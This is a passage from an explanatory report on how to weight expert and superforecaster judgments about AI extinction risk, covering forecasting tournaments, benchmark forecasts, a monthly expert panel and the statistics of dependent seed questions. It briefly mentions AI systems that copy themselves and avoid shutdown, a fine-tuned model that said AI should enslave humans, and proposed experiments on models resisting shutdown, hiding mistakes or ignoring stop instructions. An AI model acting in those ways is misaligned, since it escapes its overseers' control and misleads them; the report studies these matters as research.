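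Only eight people rated the questions, and all of them were relatively sceptical about the risk. McCaslin and colleagues found tentative signs that the experts they interviewed would have ranked the questions differently. Superforecasters cared most about concrete harm, while experts gave more weight to whether developers had succeeded in aligning AI with human intentions. A list of seed questions would therefore depend partly on which group helped to write it.

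For some questions that separate the two sides, it is also unclear which side an answer supports. The experts thought extinction more than twice as likely if there was a *warning shot*, an alarming but limited event that reveals the danger. A reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study objected that such an event might reduce the risk by making governments and companies take it more seriously. He added that the most dangerous systems would probably avoid giving any warning. Someone who correctly predicted a warning shot could hold either view of what it implies about the risk.

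In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a related project by the Forecasting Research Institute, 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters, spent eight weeks in April and May 2023 reading, arguing and proposing questions that might settle their disagreement. The typical sceptic worked on it for 80 hours and the typical concerned participant for 31. The sceptics' median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants did not attribute their changes to the arguments they had heard.

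One of the best questions the researchers found was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could, for example, copy itself autonomously and avoid shutdown. The sceptics were unmoved by theoretical arguments but would take a real demonstration seriously, and the concerned group would worry less if years of progress went by without one. But the researchers expected the answer to one of their top questions to close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups, roughly one percentage point out of 20. If each answer closed 5% of the remaining gap, it would take 14 independent questions to halve it, and the institute doesn't know how correlated its existing questions are.

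Capability forecasts did little to separate the groups. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would surpass human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88%. The groups also did not disagree strongly about progress in many abilities or about near-term economic effects. A panel that scored its members on forecasts of benchmark results would therefore be testing them mostly on questions on which the groups already agree.

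The groups differed over how soon far more capable systems would follow, how often AI would develop goals that endanger people, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The sceptics also started from the assumption that the world would change slowly, as it usually has, while the concerned group started from the example of species that died out when humans arrived. Their estimates for a broader set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years were much closer, at 30% and 40%.

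A one-point expected change is a sobering result, since the participants chose the questions themselves and had every reason to look for good ones. But it is an average over the possible answers, some of which would have larger effects. The institute also notes that people who disagree this strongly probably can't expect any single question to bring them together, because if they could, they would already disagree less.

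A regulator could use the answer to the METR question without scoring the experts. If testers find that AI systems can copy themselves and avoid shutdown, that is evidence about AI, and every panel member can revise their estimate in response. To use the METR question as a seed question, the regulator would also have to assume that whoever predicted the answer is better at judging the risk from superintelligence. The Forecasting Research Institute expects most of its questions to have answers in 2030, when it will be clearer which group predicted the intervening years better. The institute leaves open how far to trust that group's estimate for 2100.

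## Near-term AI forecasts put to the test

Participants in the 2022 tournament that produced the 3% and 0.38% estimates of extinction from AI by 2100 also answered questions about the next few years. The organisers wanted evidence before 2100 of whom to trust, so they planned to check whether people who did well on the near-term questions held different views about the distant ones. By mid-2025 they had enough answers for a first check.

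### The tournament and its risk estimates

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Its 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Of the experts, 32 worked on AI and the rest on nuclear weapons, biological threats, climate change or general long-run risks. Participants forecast alone, then in teams, and in the later stages the superforecasters and the experts tried to persuade each other. The organisers rewarded accuracy and good written arguments. On questions about 2100, they rewarded people for correctly predicting other participants' answers.

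The AI experts' median probability of extinction from AI was 3%, about eight times the superforecasters'. The superforecasters gave a higher probability, 2.13%, to an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, compared with 4% for a nuclear one. In a separate survey of the participants, they put the risk of extinction from AI at 0.225%, and at 1% if they assumed that artificial general intelligence or something equally transformative would exist by 2070. Their optimism therefore rested partly on expecting slow progress, but even when they assumed fast progress, their estimate was only a third of the experts'.

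Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side moved the other much in four months of discussion. They think this would be puzzling if the participants had been carefully weighing faint clues about the distant future, but makes more sense if people look for confirmation of what they already believe when there is little risk that the outcome will embarrass them. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, thought the organisers had spread the discussion too thinly over 59 questions and should have concentrated on a few, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability.

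The 3% should not be read as the opinion of the AI field. The experts volunteered for months of unusual work, and 51% of them dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which prioritizes threats to human survival, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

### How the near-term forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. These covered subjects including bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* summarises the results. The table gives the average probability that each group assigned in 2022 to four AI results that later occurred.

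| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. Each of the four results favours the experts by a factor of between two and four. Multiplying these factors gives odds of about 65 to 1, which is far too high because multiplying assumes that the results are independent, and one surge of progress in language models probably caused most of them. Weighting the two extinction estimates at 65 to 1 would give 2.96%, compared with 1.7% from a simple average.

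The specialists' advantage disappeared on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The specialists expected faster change than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate.

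Over all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts forecasting in their own field were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, about the difference between the 50th and 57th percentiles, which is too small to distinguish from chance. A regulator who weighted the groups by overall accuracy would therefore treat them as equals. The superforecasters' record on politics and economics gave them no detectable advantage over the specialists, although both groups were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public.

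Two simple rules also beat the typical participant. One was to predict no change, and the other was to predict that the current trend would continue. They did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, or about things that change slowly. Such questions hardly separate good forecasters from bad ones.

Combining forecasts improved accuracy much more than choosing between the groups. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts, a difference more than five times the gap between the groups. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

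The early results are also slightly unfair to people who expected slow progress. The olympiad question asked in which year AI would win a gold medal, and it had an answer by 2025 only because AI had won one. If progress had been slow, the question would still be open and nobody would have lost points on it. But someone who wrongly expects a breakthrough by 2030 can't be shown wrong until then. The next batch of questions will be scored that year, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

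### Accuracy and beliefs about 2100

The researchers then sorted the participants into four groups by their accuracy on the 38 questions and compared the groups' risk estimates for 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero, for AI and for the other threats, and none was statistically significant. The institute concluded that short-term accuracy so far gives only limited evidence about whose long-term estimates to believe.

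Neither the worried nor the unworried participants were clearly better forecasters over the first three years. This weakens both the popular argument that the risk must be tiny because the best forecasters say so and the one that the people who worry most about AI have been proved right about it. Weighting this group by accuracy would also not have changed its estimate of extinction risk much, though in a panel of ten the weights could still change the estimate a lot by chance.

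The result is much weaker evidence on whether short-term skill carries over to long-term questions. A direct test would compare people's short-term accuracy with how close their risk estimates are to the truth, which nobody knows. Suppose that skill carried over fully and that the best estimate of the risk on today's evidence was 1%. The most accurate forecasters would then give answers near 1%, while the least accurate would be scattered, some at 0.01% and others at 30%. If the scatter was even on both sides, the two groups would have the same median and the correlation between accuracy and estimated risk would be zero.

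In that case, the evidence of transfer would be closer agreement among the best forecasters than among the worst, so comparing the spread of answers in the four accuracy groups would be more informative than comparing their medians. Closer agreement still wouldn't prove transfer, since good forecasters may agree because they use the same methods and read the same sources.

A strong correlation would also have been hard to interpret. People who habitually expect little change would do well on questions about variables that change slowly, and they would tend to give low probabilities to extinction. Accurate forecasters would then have given lower risk estimates than inaccurate ones, whether or not they understood AI.

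The tournament may also have been too noisy to detect a real relationship. Some participants complained afterwards about careless answers, such as giving an event a higher probability of happening by 2030 than by 2050. In a related survey of the public, the median estimate of extinction risk ranged from 5% to about 1 in 15 million, depending on the question's format and the examples given with it. Tournament participants were probably less sensitive to the format, though it is unclear how much less.

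Noise of this kind shrinks correlations. Suppose that the true correlation between forecasting skill and estimated risk is 0.3, that 40% of the variation in accuracy scores reflects lasting skill, and that 60% of the variation in stated risks reflects settled opinion (all three numbers are invented). The correlation that researchers would expect to observe is:

0.3 × √(0.4 × 0.6) = 0.15

With 169 people, a correlation has to be slightly larger than this to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so a modest relationship could easily go undetected, particularly as only some of the 38 questions were about AI. Skill at predicting the price of hydrogen may have little to do with skill at predicting AI developments, and combining the two hides any pattern specific to the AI questions.

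Karger and colleagues found that the participants most worried about AI gave particularly extreme long-range forecasts but not particularly extreme short-range ones. Near-term scores could therefore hardly distinguish them from the other participants.

### The 2025 forecasting survey

Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked people to predict the state of AI at the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, analysed the answers with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, which had published a widely discussed scenario of rapid AI progress. The 421 respondents were very different from the typical participant in the tournament. Half of them expected AI that does every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such AI would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

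| Question | Value when asked | Median forecast | Outcome | Share of 80% ranges containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine learning problems (human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing real software problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld: simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
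| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's most important problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |

The benchmark forecasts were much better than those from 2022. Two of the five medians were almost exactly right, and the only large miss was on Cybench. Some respondents had expected companies not to publish high cybersecurity scores because they would attract scrutiny.

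The ranges were also good. On average, about 77% of the 80% ranges contained the outcome, whereas most of the professional experts in the classical-model studies failed their calibration tests. But only a little over a third of the respondents to each question gave a usable range, and they may have been the most careful ones. Epoch raised the OSWorld result from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing its review, so the figure of 85.8% may refer to the older result.

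Some of the success was luck, because the 40% forecast combined low forecasts made before a major announcement with high ones made after it. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, a model that raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to about 25%. The median forecast was about 30% below the eventual result before the announcement and about 10% above it afterwards. Part of the error on SWE-bench Verified may come from the benchmark itself. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that it had audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. Respondents who overestimated the score may have been better judges of AI's coding ability than their results suggest.

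Epoch checked whether forecasters' views about the more distant future were related to their accuracy. Those who expected human-level AI by 2030 made bolder benchmark forecasts than those who expected it later, but scored slightly worse on average (−0.014 compared with +0.059). The difference is tiny relative to the range of individual scores, about −6 to 2, and a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 39% of the time.

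A respondent can expect human-level AI late without expecting slow progress on benchmarks. Epoch gives the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of the AI Futures Project's scenario, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who has argued that such AI is decades away. A crucial difference between them is how well they think benchmarks measure progress towards it. The two could give the same forecasts for every benchmark in the table and still disagree by decades about when human-level AI will arrive.

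Epoch's analysis does not compare respondents' accuracy with their estimates of the risk. Three-quarters of them put the risk above 10%, so the comparison would mostly be between worried people and very worried people. A survey would need to recruit many more sceptics to show whether worried people forecast better.

### A panel that forecasts every month

The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up a larger project, which its white paper *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes as monthly surveys of experts, superforecasters and the public. There are 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. The surveys began in June 2025 and the institute plans to continue them until 2028, which should give each member a record on many questions about the same subject. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's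 announcement, one aim is to track whose predictions prove most accurate. Sarma and colleagues add that repeated surveys might show which experts revise their views sensibly in response to new evidence.

One early finding is relevant to choosing a panel on superintelligence. The institute compared pairs of the four expert groups 408 times on questions about AI progress, and only 32 comparisons (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference, when chance alone would produce about 5%. Individual experts differed a great deal, but the professions differed little. Economists, for example, were no more sceptical as a group than people in industry. Choosing experts by profession would therefore do little to change the combined forecast, and a regulator deciding which individuals to believe would need other information, such as their forecasting record.

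The first results suggest that the panel has the same weakness as the tournament. In late 2025, it forecast the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% shortly after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. Before that, the four leading models had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. The progress was therefore smaller than a jump from 7% to 33% suggests, but the score still reached the median forecast for 2030 about five years early.

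The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a similar case from spring 2026. The panel forecast the longest software task that any AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. When the survey opened on 20 April, METR's best measurement was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey had closed and with more than seven months of the year left, METR published a measurement of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

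In the first surveys, 23% of the experts expected AI to saturate FrontierMath by the end of 2030. The Chinese outlet QbitAI reported in September 2026 that Epoch had declared the benchmark's hardest tier saturated, after OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on it. If that meets the panel's definition of saturation, the other 77% were proved wrong within about a year.

These are misses by the panel as a whole. An analyst would need each member's score to set performance weights, but as of the spring 2026 survey the institute was reporting notable misses and had not yet reported a ranking. It has said it wants to identify the members who were most accurate on questions like the programming one and see what they believe about other topics. This would repeat the tournament's comparison with far more questions about AI, but even a clear link between accuracy and beliefs would not show that the accurate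 members are right about the long run.

Members have already revised some of their long-run views. The 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both the first survey and the one in spring 2026 rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, on which credit cards are a 7 and electricity an 8. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which roughly halved the gap between the groups. The revisions went in the direction the benchmark results suggested, but nobody can yet say whether they were the right size.

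### Is underestimating AI a habit?

Forecasters had also underestimated AI progress before the tournament. In 2021, the machine learning professor Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest in which professional forecasters predicted scores on MATH and MMLU, and they substantially underestimated both. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adds that forecasters did so again in a follow-up contest for 2023, and that experts underestimated progress even more. In the tournament, however, the superforecasters were further off than the experts. A regulator relying on only one of these contests could therefore have reached the opposite conclusion from the other about whether generalists or specialists are better judges of AI.

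Metaculus has a better record, though the evidence comes from its own review. Critics had claimed that its forecasts on yes-or-no questions about AI were little better than coin tosses. Metaculus replied that their Brier score of 0.207 was better than chance. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, so lower is better and always saying 50% scores 0.25. A forecaster who was always 71% sure of an answer, and right 71% of the time, would score about 0.206, which is useful but far from foresight. Metaculus found that its forecasters did better on questions about quantities, the type of question the classical model uses.

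Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, written after conversations with staff at the Forecasting Research Institute, examines why skilled forecasters keep underestimating AI. By 2026, forecasting programs matched the best humans on ordinary questions but also underestimated AI. One explanation is that forecasters have repeated a single mistake many times, in which case they may do better later. Another is that forecasting AI requires a different approach. Good forecasters usually start from how often similar things have happened and adjust slightly, while people who reason from one big idea usually do badly. On AI, however, the idea that systems keep improving as developers use more computing power and data has often led to better forecasts than the cautious approach.

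If the second explanation is right, a regulator can learn little about experts' judgment on AI from their good record on elections, and a good record on AI benchmarks may mainly identify people who believe in that one idea, which is about capability, not safety.

### Predicting safety results

The 2025 survey also asked respondents for the probability that OpenAI's risk ratings for its models would rise during the year. OpenAI was rating its models as low, medium, high or critical in several risk areas. The median forecast was 60% for a rise from low to medium in cybersecurity, 65% for the same rise in the models' ability to act autonomously, and 30% for a rise from medium to high in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. All three ratings rose. A fourth question, on persuasion, had no answer because OpenAI dropped that category in April 2025.

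The average squared error of the three median forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Three questions are too few to read much into this. All three also resolved yes, so ranking the respondents would favour whoever gave the highest probabilities. OpenAI rated its own models, and some respondents had thought it would be reluctant to report increases, so a good score may partly reflect an understanding of the company.

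Many respondents argued that a model would struggle to invent a truly new biological threat, and Epoch agrees with them. But a model could also reach the high rating by giving meaningful help to people with only basic training, which the respondents failed to expect.

Specialists made a similar mistake. In July 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute published a study of AI and biological risk in which the median expert put the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. The figure rose to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most of the experts thought AI would not do so until after 2030, but the researchers found that a model OpenAI had released in April 2025 already appeared to have done it.

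Accuracy about capabilities greatly affected risk estimates here, because an expert who had forecast the test result correctly would have used the 1.5% instead of the 0.3%. The superforecasters in the tournament also raised their estimate of extinction risk after assuming early general intelligence. But the consensus clause in the *Statement on Superintelligence* concerns a system that someone is about to build, so the regulator would already be assuming the capability. Skill at predicting when it arrives would then be of little use. Experts would disagree about the risk given that capability (the 1.5%), which the virology test can't check.

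In 2025, METR randomly allowed or forbade AI tools on 246 tasks that 16 experienced open-source programmers were doing in their own projects. The programmers expected the tools to cut their working time by 24%. Before METR published the results, economists predicted a cut of 39% and machine learning experts 38%. The programmers took 19% longer with the tools. The experiment measured productivity, not safety, but it shows that people who knew a lot about AI systems could be wrong about even the direction of the effect when people use them. The forecasters also overestimated AI, whereas nearly all the benchmark misses were underestimates.

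A safety experiment from the same year also surprised experts. Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues trained a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The training data had nothing to do with ethics or politics, but the model sometimes said that AI should enslave humans and gave dangerous advice on unrelated subjects. It gave answers like these about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions, while the original model never did. Before publication, the researchers had asked experts to predict the results of such experiments, and most did not expect this one.

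A seed question is meant to distinguish good judges from bad ones, and it can't do that if nearly everyone gets it wrong. Such widespread error does show that experts had a poor understanding of how training shapes a model's behaviour, which a regulator would want to know. But famous surprises make experts look worse than a random sample of experiments would, because people write little about experiments that came out as expected.

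None of these projects shows whether people who forecast capabilities well also forecast safety results well. The 2025 survey came closest because it asked the same respondents both kinds of question, but three yes-or-no questions about OpenAI's risk ratings are too few to measure anyone's skill. One hint is that the respondents as a group did well on benchmarks but worse on the risk ratings and revenue. Epoch suspects this was partly because they had less good data to extrapolate from. Forecasters have even less to go on for safety experiments, which are often the first of their kind.

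The missing study would not be hard to run. Researchers could ask a few hundred people to give ranges for 20 benchmark scores and for 20 unpublished safety results, such as the percentage of tasks in which a model ignores an instruction to stop. They could score the two sets separately and see whether the same people did well on both. If not, benchmark forecasts would be poor seed questions for weighting experts even on the safety of present systems.

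## Seed questions that share a common cause

Twenty questions about benchmark scores give fewer than twenty independent tests of an expert. If a new training method makes AI systems better at mathematics, coding and computer use in the same year, an expert who did not foresee it will be too low on all three, while one who always expects fast progress will do well on them. The classical model treats these as three separate pieces of evidence about each expert.

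### How closely measures of AI move together

AI systems that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* compares how 17 benchmarks rank the same models and reports a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The comparison includes METR's measurements of the longest tasks that models can complete. A single underlying factor accounts for 75% of the variation in scores in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), which covers 156 language models, and for 79.4% in *One Capability or Many?* (2026).

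These figures partly reflect the passage of time, since a 2025 model will outscore a 2019 model on almost any test. There are also exceptions. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), which uses older benchmarks and few models, reports a correlation of only 0.04 between scores on a coding test and a test of hard general knowledge.

Seed questions share a common cause in the sense that matters here when their surprises are correlated, so that an unexpectedly high answer to one question makes an unexpectedly high answer to the next more likely. Scores that rise together don't necessarily produce correlated surprises, because a forecaster may know about the pattern and allow for it. Correlated surprises seem common for benchmarks, since participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament underestimated all four AI results.

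AI revenue is only partly tied to benchmark scores. In the survey behind Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, revenue was well above the median forecast and the SWE-bench Verified score was below it. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who finished third of the 421 respondents, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that she had been somewhat too bullish about benchmarks and much too bearish about revenue. Faster AI progress presumably raises both, but revenue also depends on customers, so a seed question about revenue adds some separate evidence.

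### What dependence does to the calibration score

Suppose an analyst accidentally asks a perfectly calibrated expert the same question ten times, and she gives the same ranges each time. All ten true answers then fall in the same bin. There is a 90% chance that it is one of the two middle bins, which gives her a calibration score of about 0.001. If it is an outer bin, her score is below one in a trillion. She fails either way because the chi-square test counts one result as ten independent results.

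Calleo's October 2026 analysis covers the cases between this and full independence. The true answer to each question lands somewhere in the expert's distribution, such as at her 80th percentile. If she is calibrated, these percentiles spread evenly from 0 to 100 over the long run. She can be calibrated even if the answers to related questions tend to land high or low together, but the chi-square test also requires that they don't.

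Let ρ be the correlation between two questions' positions, measured on a normal scale. It is roughly the share of the variation in each surprise that comes from a common cause. The *design effect*, a term from survey statistics, is the factor by which dependence inflates the test statistic on average. The effective number of seed questions is then:

effective number = N / design effect

If an analyst averages N equally correlated measurements, the design effect is 1 + (N − 1)ρ, so at ρ = 0.25 even a million measurements are worth no more than four independent ones. The classical model suffers less than this, because it only counts the answers in four bins, and two answers can move together without changing bins. Calleo assumes that the dependence has the form of a normal distribution, and shows that with 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles the design effect is at least 1 + 0.271 × (N − 1) × ρₘᵢₙ, where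 ρₘᵢₙ is the smallest correlation between any two questions. Dividing N by this gives a number that grows with N but never reaches 1/(0.271 × ρₘᵢₙ). Therefore:

effective number < 3.684 / ρₘᵢₙ

If the smallest correlation between any two questions is 0.25, no number of questions is worth more than about 15 independent ones. This limit is a little too high. If every pair had a correlation of exactly 0.25, then by Calleo's full formula ten questions would be worth about six independent ones, and 100 would be worth about 11.

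### Simulated and real panels

Calleo simulated panels of six perfectly calibrated experts whose seed questions shared a source of surprise. A test at the 5% level should reject about 5% of such experts. The table gives the results for independent questions and for the most strongly dependent questions in the simulation.

| Seed questions | Rejected, independent questions | Rejected, strongly dependent questions | Effective number when dependent |
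|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.9% | 14.3% | 6 |
| 30 | 5.2% | 39.1% | 10 |
| 50 | 5.9% | 57.1% | 11 |
| 100 | 6.1% | 68.4% | 13 |

Adding related questions makes the error worse, because the test counts each new question in full even though it adds little evidence. The error is smaller for a typical panel with ten seed questions. It does the most harm to calibrated experts who know little about the subject, because more of their surprise on each question comes from the common cause, which a better-informed colleague would have partly anticipated.

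Calleo then estimated the dependence among the seed questions in three real studies, all of which had asked for the same kinds of quantity in several regions and periods. In a study of political violence, eight of the 21 seed questions asked for the number of terrorist attacks in 2016, each in a different part of the world. The 21 questions together gave about as much information as 11 independent ones. In a second study, on terrorism and conflict, 18 questions were equivalent to about 13 independent ones, and in a third, on oil and economic growth, 20 were equivalent to about 11.

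These estimates are rough. They partly reflect a limit that Calleo set on how far the dependence could extend, and other reasonable assumptions put the first at eight to 15. Even after the correction for dependence, the panels scored poorly overall. All 15 scored experts in the political violence study had calibration scores below 0.001 before the correction, and only one came close to 0.05 after it. On the oil panel, however, the best expert rose from 0.011 to about 0.11, enough to change a reader's opinion of that expert.

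### The two experts again

The simplest correction is to divide the test statistic by the design effect before computing the score from the chi-square distribution. Excalibur has long had a setting that does this, called calibration power, but analysts had no statistical basis for choosing its value.

Suppose that the ten seed questions for the invented experts A and B had a design effect of 2, as ten questions with correlations of about 0.3 would. Dividing by 2 lowers A's statistic from 2.11 to 1.05 and B's from 10.62 to 5.31. A's calibration score then rises from 0.55 to 0.79, and B's from 0.014 to 0.15. Multiplying by their information scores, 1.0 for A and 1.8 for B, gives 0.79 for A and 0.27 for B, so A's share of the weight falls from about 96% to about 74%.

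B would now pass the test at the 5% level, and his opinion would affect the result much more. For the target percentage where A gave 5, 15 and 25 and B gave 40, 50 and 60, the combined probability of an answer above 40 would rise from about 8% to about 27%.

In Calleo's simulations, the corrected weights gave forecasts that were about as good as those from the original weights, or slightly worse. The correction weakens the evidence against bad experts as well as good ones. In one set of strongly dependent panels, the original score rejected 76% of the miscalibrated experts and the corrected score only 56%. Calleo therefore recommends the correction for interpreting scores and setting cut-offs, and does not claim that it improves the pooled answer.

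The choice of cut-off mattered more. On new questions, weights that excluded nobody had 13% to 19% less error than equal weights, while weights with the optimised cut-off did little or no better than equal weights. This evidence is simulated, but it supports Aspinall's practice of giving every expert some weight.

### One history

To apply the correction, an analyst must estimate the dependence, usually from the same answers that determine the scores. Suppose all ten true answers land high in an expert's ranges. She may tend to guess too low, which should count against her. Or something unusual may have pushed all ten quantities up together, which would sometimes happen even if she were well calibrated. Ten answers from one history are not enough to fully separate these explanations.

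Calleo's estimate uses only the order in which the answers fall within an expert's ranges, to avoid excusing biased experts. Answers at her 91st, 95th and 99th percentiles have the same order as answers at her 10th, 50th and 90th, so a bias that affects every question leaves the estimate unchanged. For the same reason, the estimate can detect a shock that affects some of the questions, such as those about one region, but not a common cause that affects them all equally.

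Calleo does not discuss AI, so what follows is an inference from the general result. The overall pace of AI progress is a cause of this second kind, since it affects nearly every benchmark question. Forecasters in 2022 gave low probabilities to scores that AI systems went on to reach. Their record of misses would be the same whether they were biased, for instance by a habit of expecting little change, or judged sensibly on the evidence of mid-2022 before a few years of unusually fast progress.

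If the four AI results in the tournament had been independent, they would have favoured the AI experts over the superforecasters by about 65 to 1. Calleo's correction is roughly equivalent to taking a root of those odds. If the four results were worth two independent ones, the square root gives about 8 to 1, and if they were worth only one, the fourth root gives about 3 to 1. The weighted probability of extinction from AI would be 2.96% at 65 to 1, 2.7% at 8 to 1 and 2.3% at 3 to 1. All three figures assume that accuracy on benchmarks carries over to forecasts of extinction.

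We can't rerun history, but several rounds of forecasts are a partial substitute. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) discuss the same problem for AI forecasters in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*. Many questions about American politics in 2025 depended on who won the 2024 presidential election, so a forecaster who treated one result as certain had about an even chance of an excellent score. The paper recommends testing forecasters over several separate periods and changing the forecast date each time, so that no single event affects more than one test. An expert on a panel about AI could make a similar gamble by answering every question as if fast progress were certain.

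Repeated rounds can also help to tell bias from bad luck. Forecasters can adjust after AI beats their expectations, so errors that keep falling in the same direction suggest bias. Forecasts of AI benchmarks were too low in the 2021 contest, the 2022 tournament and the follow-up contest for 2023. If each round had been equally likely to miss in either direction, all three would have been too low one time in eight. This is only weak evidence of bias, particularly because the rounds overlapped in time and respondents to the survey about 2025 got most of the benchmarks about right.

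### A more independent set of questions

An analyst can do more about dependence when choosing the questions than afterwards. Suppose there are 20 questions in equal families, with a correlation of 0.5 between questions in the same family and none between families (both figures are invented). Calleo's formula gives these effective numbers:

| How the 20 questions divide | Effective number |
|---|---|
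| One family of 20 | 4 |
| Two families of 10 | 7 |
| Four families of 5 | 11 |
| Ten families of 2 | 17 |

Eight AI benchmark scores due on the same day would be close to a single family of questions. A better list might include one or two of them, along with questions about revenue, public opinion, reported incidents and the results of safety experiments. The survey in the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* already combines benchmark scores with revenue and public opinion.

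Some questions can be written so that the overall pace of progress largely cancels out. An analyst could ask how much larger the lead of a company's next model over a rival's will be on computer tasks than in mathematics, rather than asking for the best score on a mathematics benchmark. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found a small pattern of this kind after removing general capability. Anthropic's Claude models were relatively strong on multi-step computer tasks and weaker on vision and advanced mathematics. The pattern was only borderline significant, but expecting fast progress would not have helped anyone predict it.

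Unpublished safety experiments on existing models have the advantage that their results do not depend on how fast AI will improve. But 20 experiments on one model would all reflect the peculiarities of its training, and an expert who misjudged that training would be wrong about most of them. The experiments should therefore cover models from several developers and several kinds of behaviour, such as resisting shutdown, hiding mistakes and following harmful instructions.

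Calleo also advises analysts to record what each question measures, where and for what period. This takes little effort when they write the question and lets them estimate the dependence later. In cross-validation, they should keep related questions in the same fold. If an analyst sets the weights from four benchmark scores and tests them on two others from the same year, the test will favor experts who were right about that year. Testing the weights on the safety experiments instead would show whether the same experts also do well on questions with a different cause.

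Choosing seed questions for their independence makes them less relevant to the safety of superintelligence. A question about public concern over technology has little in common with one about a shutdown experiment, so it is a useful separate test, but it also has little to do with whether anyone could control a superintelligent system. If the analyst drops it, the remaining questions are more relevant on average, but there are fewer independent ones to tell the experts apart.

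## Scoring experts when no answer will be known

An analyst who can't find enough relevant seed questions could try to score the experts without known answers. Economists and psychologists have devised several ways to do this, mostly for opinion surveys and long-range forecasts. All of them use the panel members' own opinions in place of the missing answer.

### Asking the experts about one another

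The simplest method is to ask each expert how much weight the others deserve. Each might divide 100 points among the panel, and the analyst would use the totals as weights. In 1974 the statistician Morris DeGroot described a version in which each expert replaces her estimate with an average of the whole panel's estimates, using weights she chose, and then repeats this with the revised estimates. Under fairly mild conditions, everyone ends up with the same number. An expert has the most influence on it if the colleagues who trust her are themselves widely trusted.

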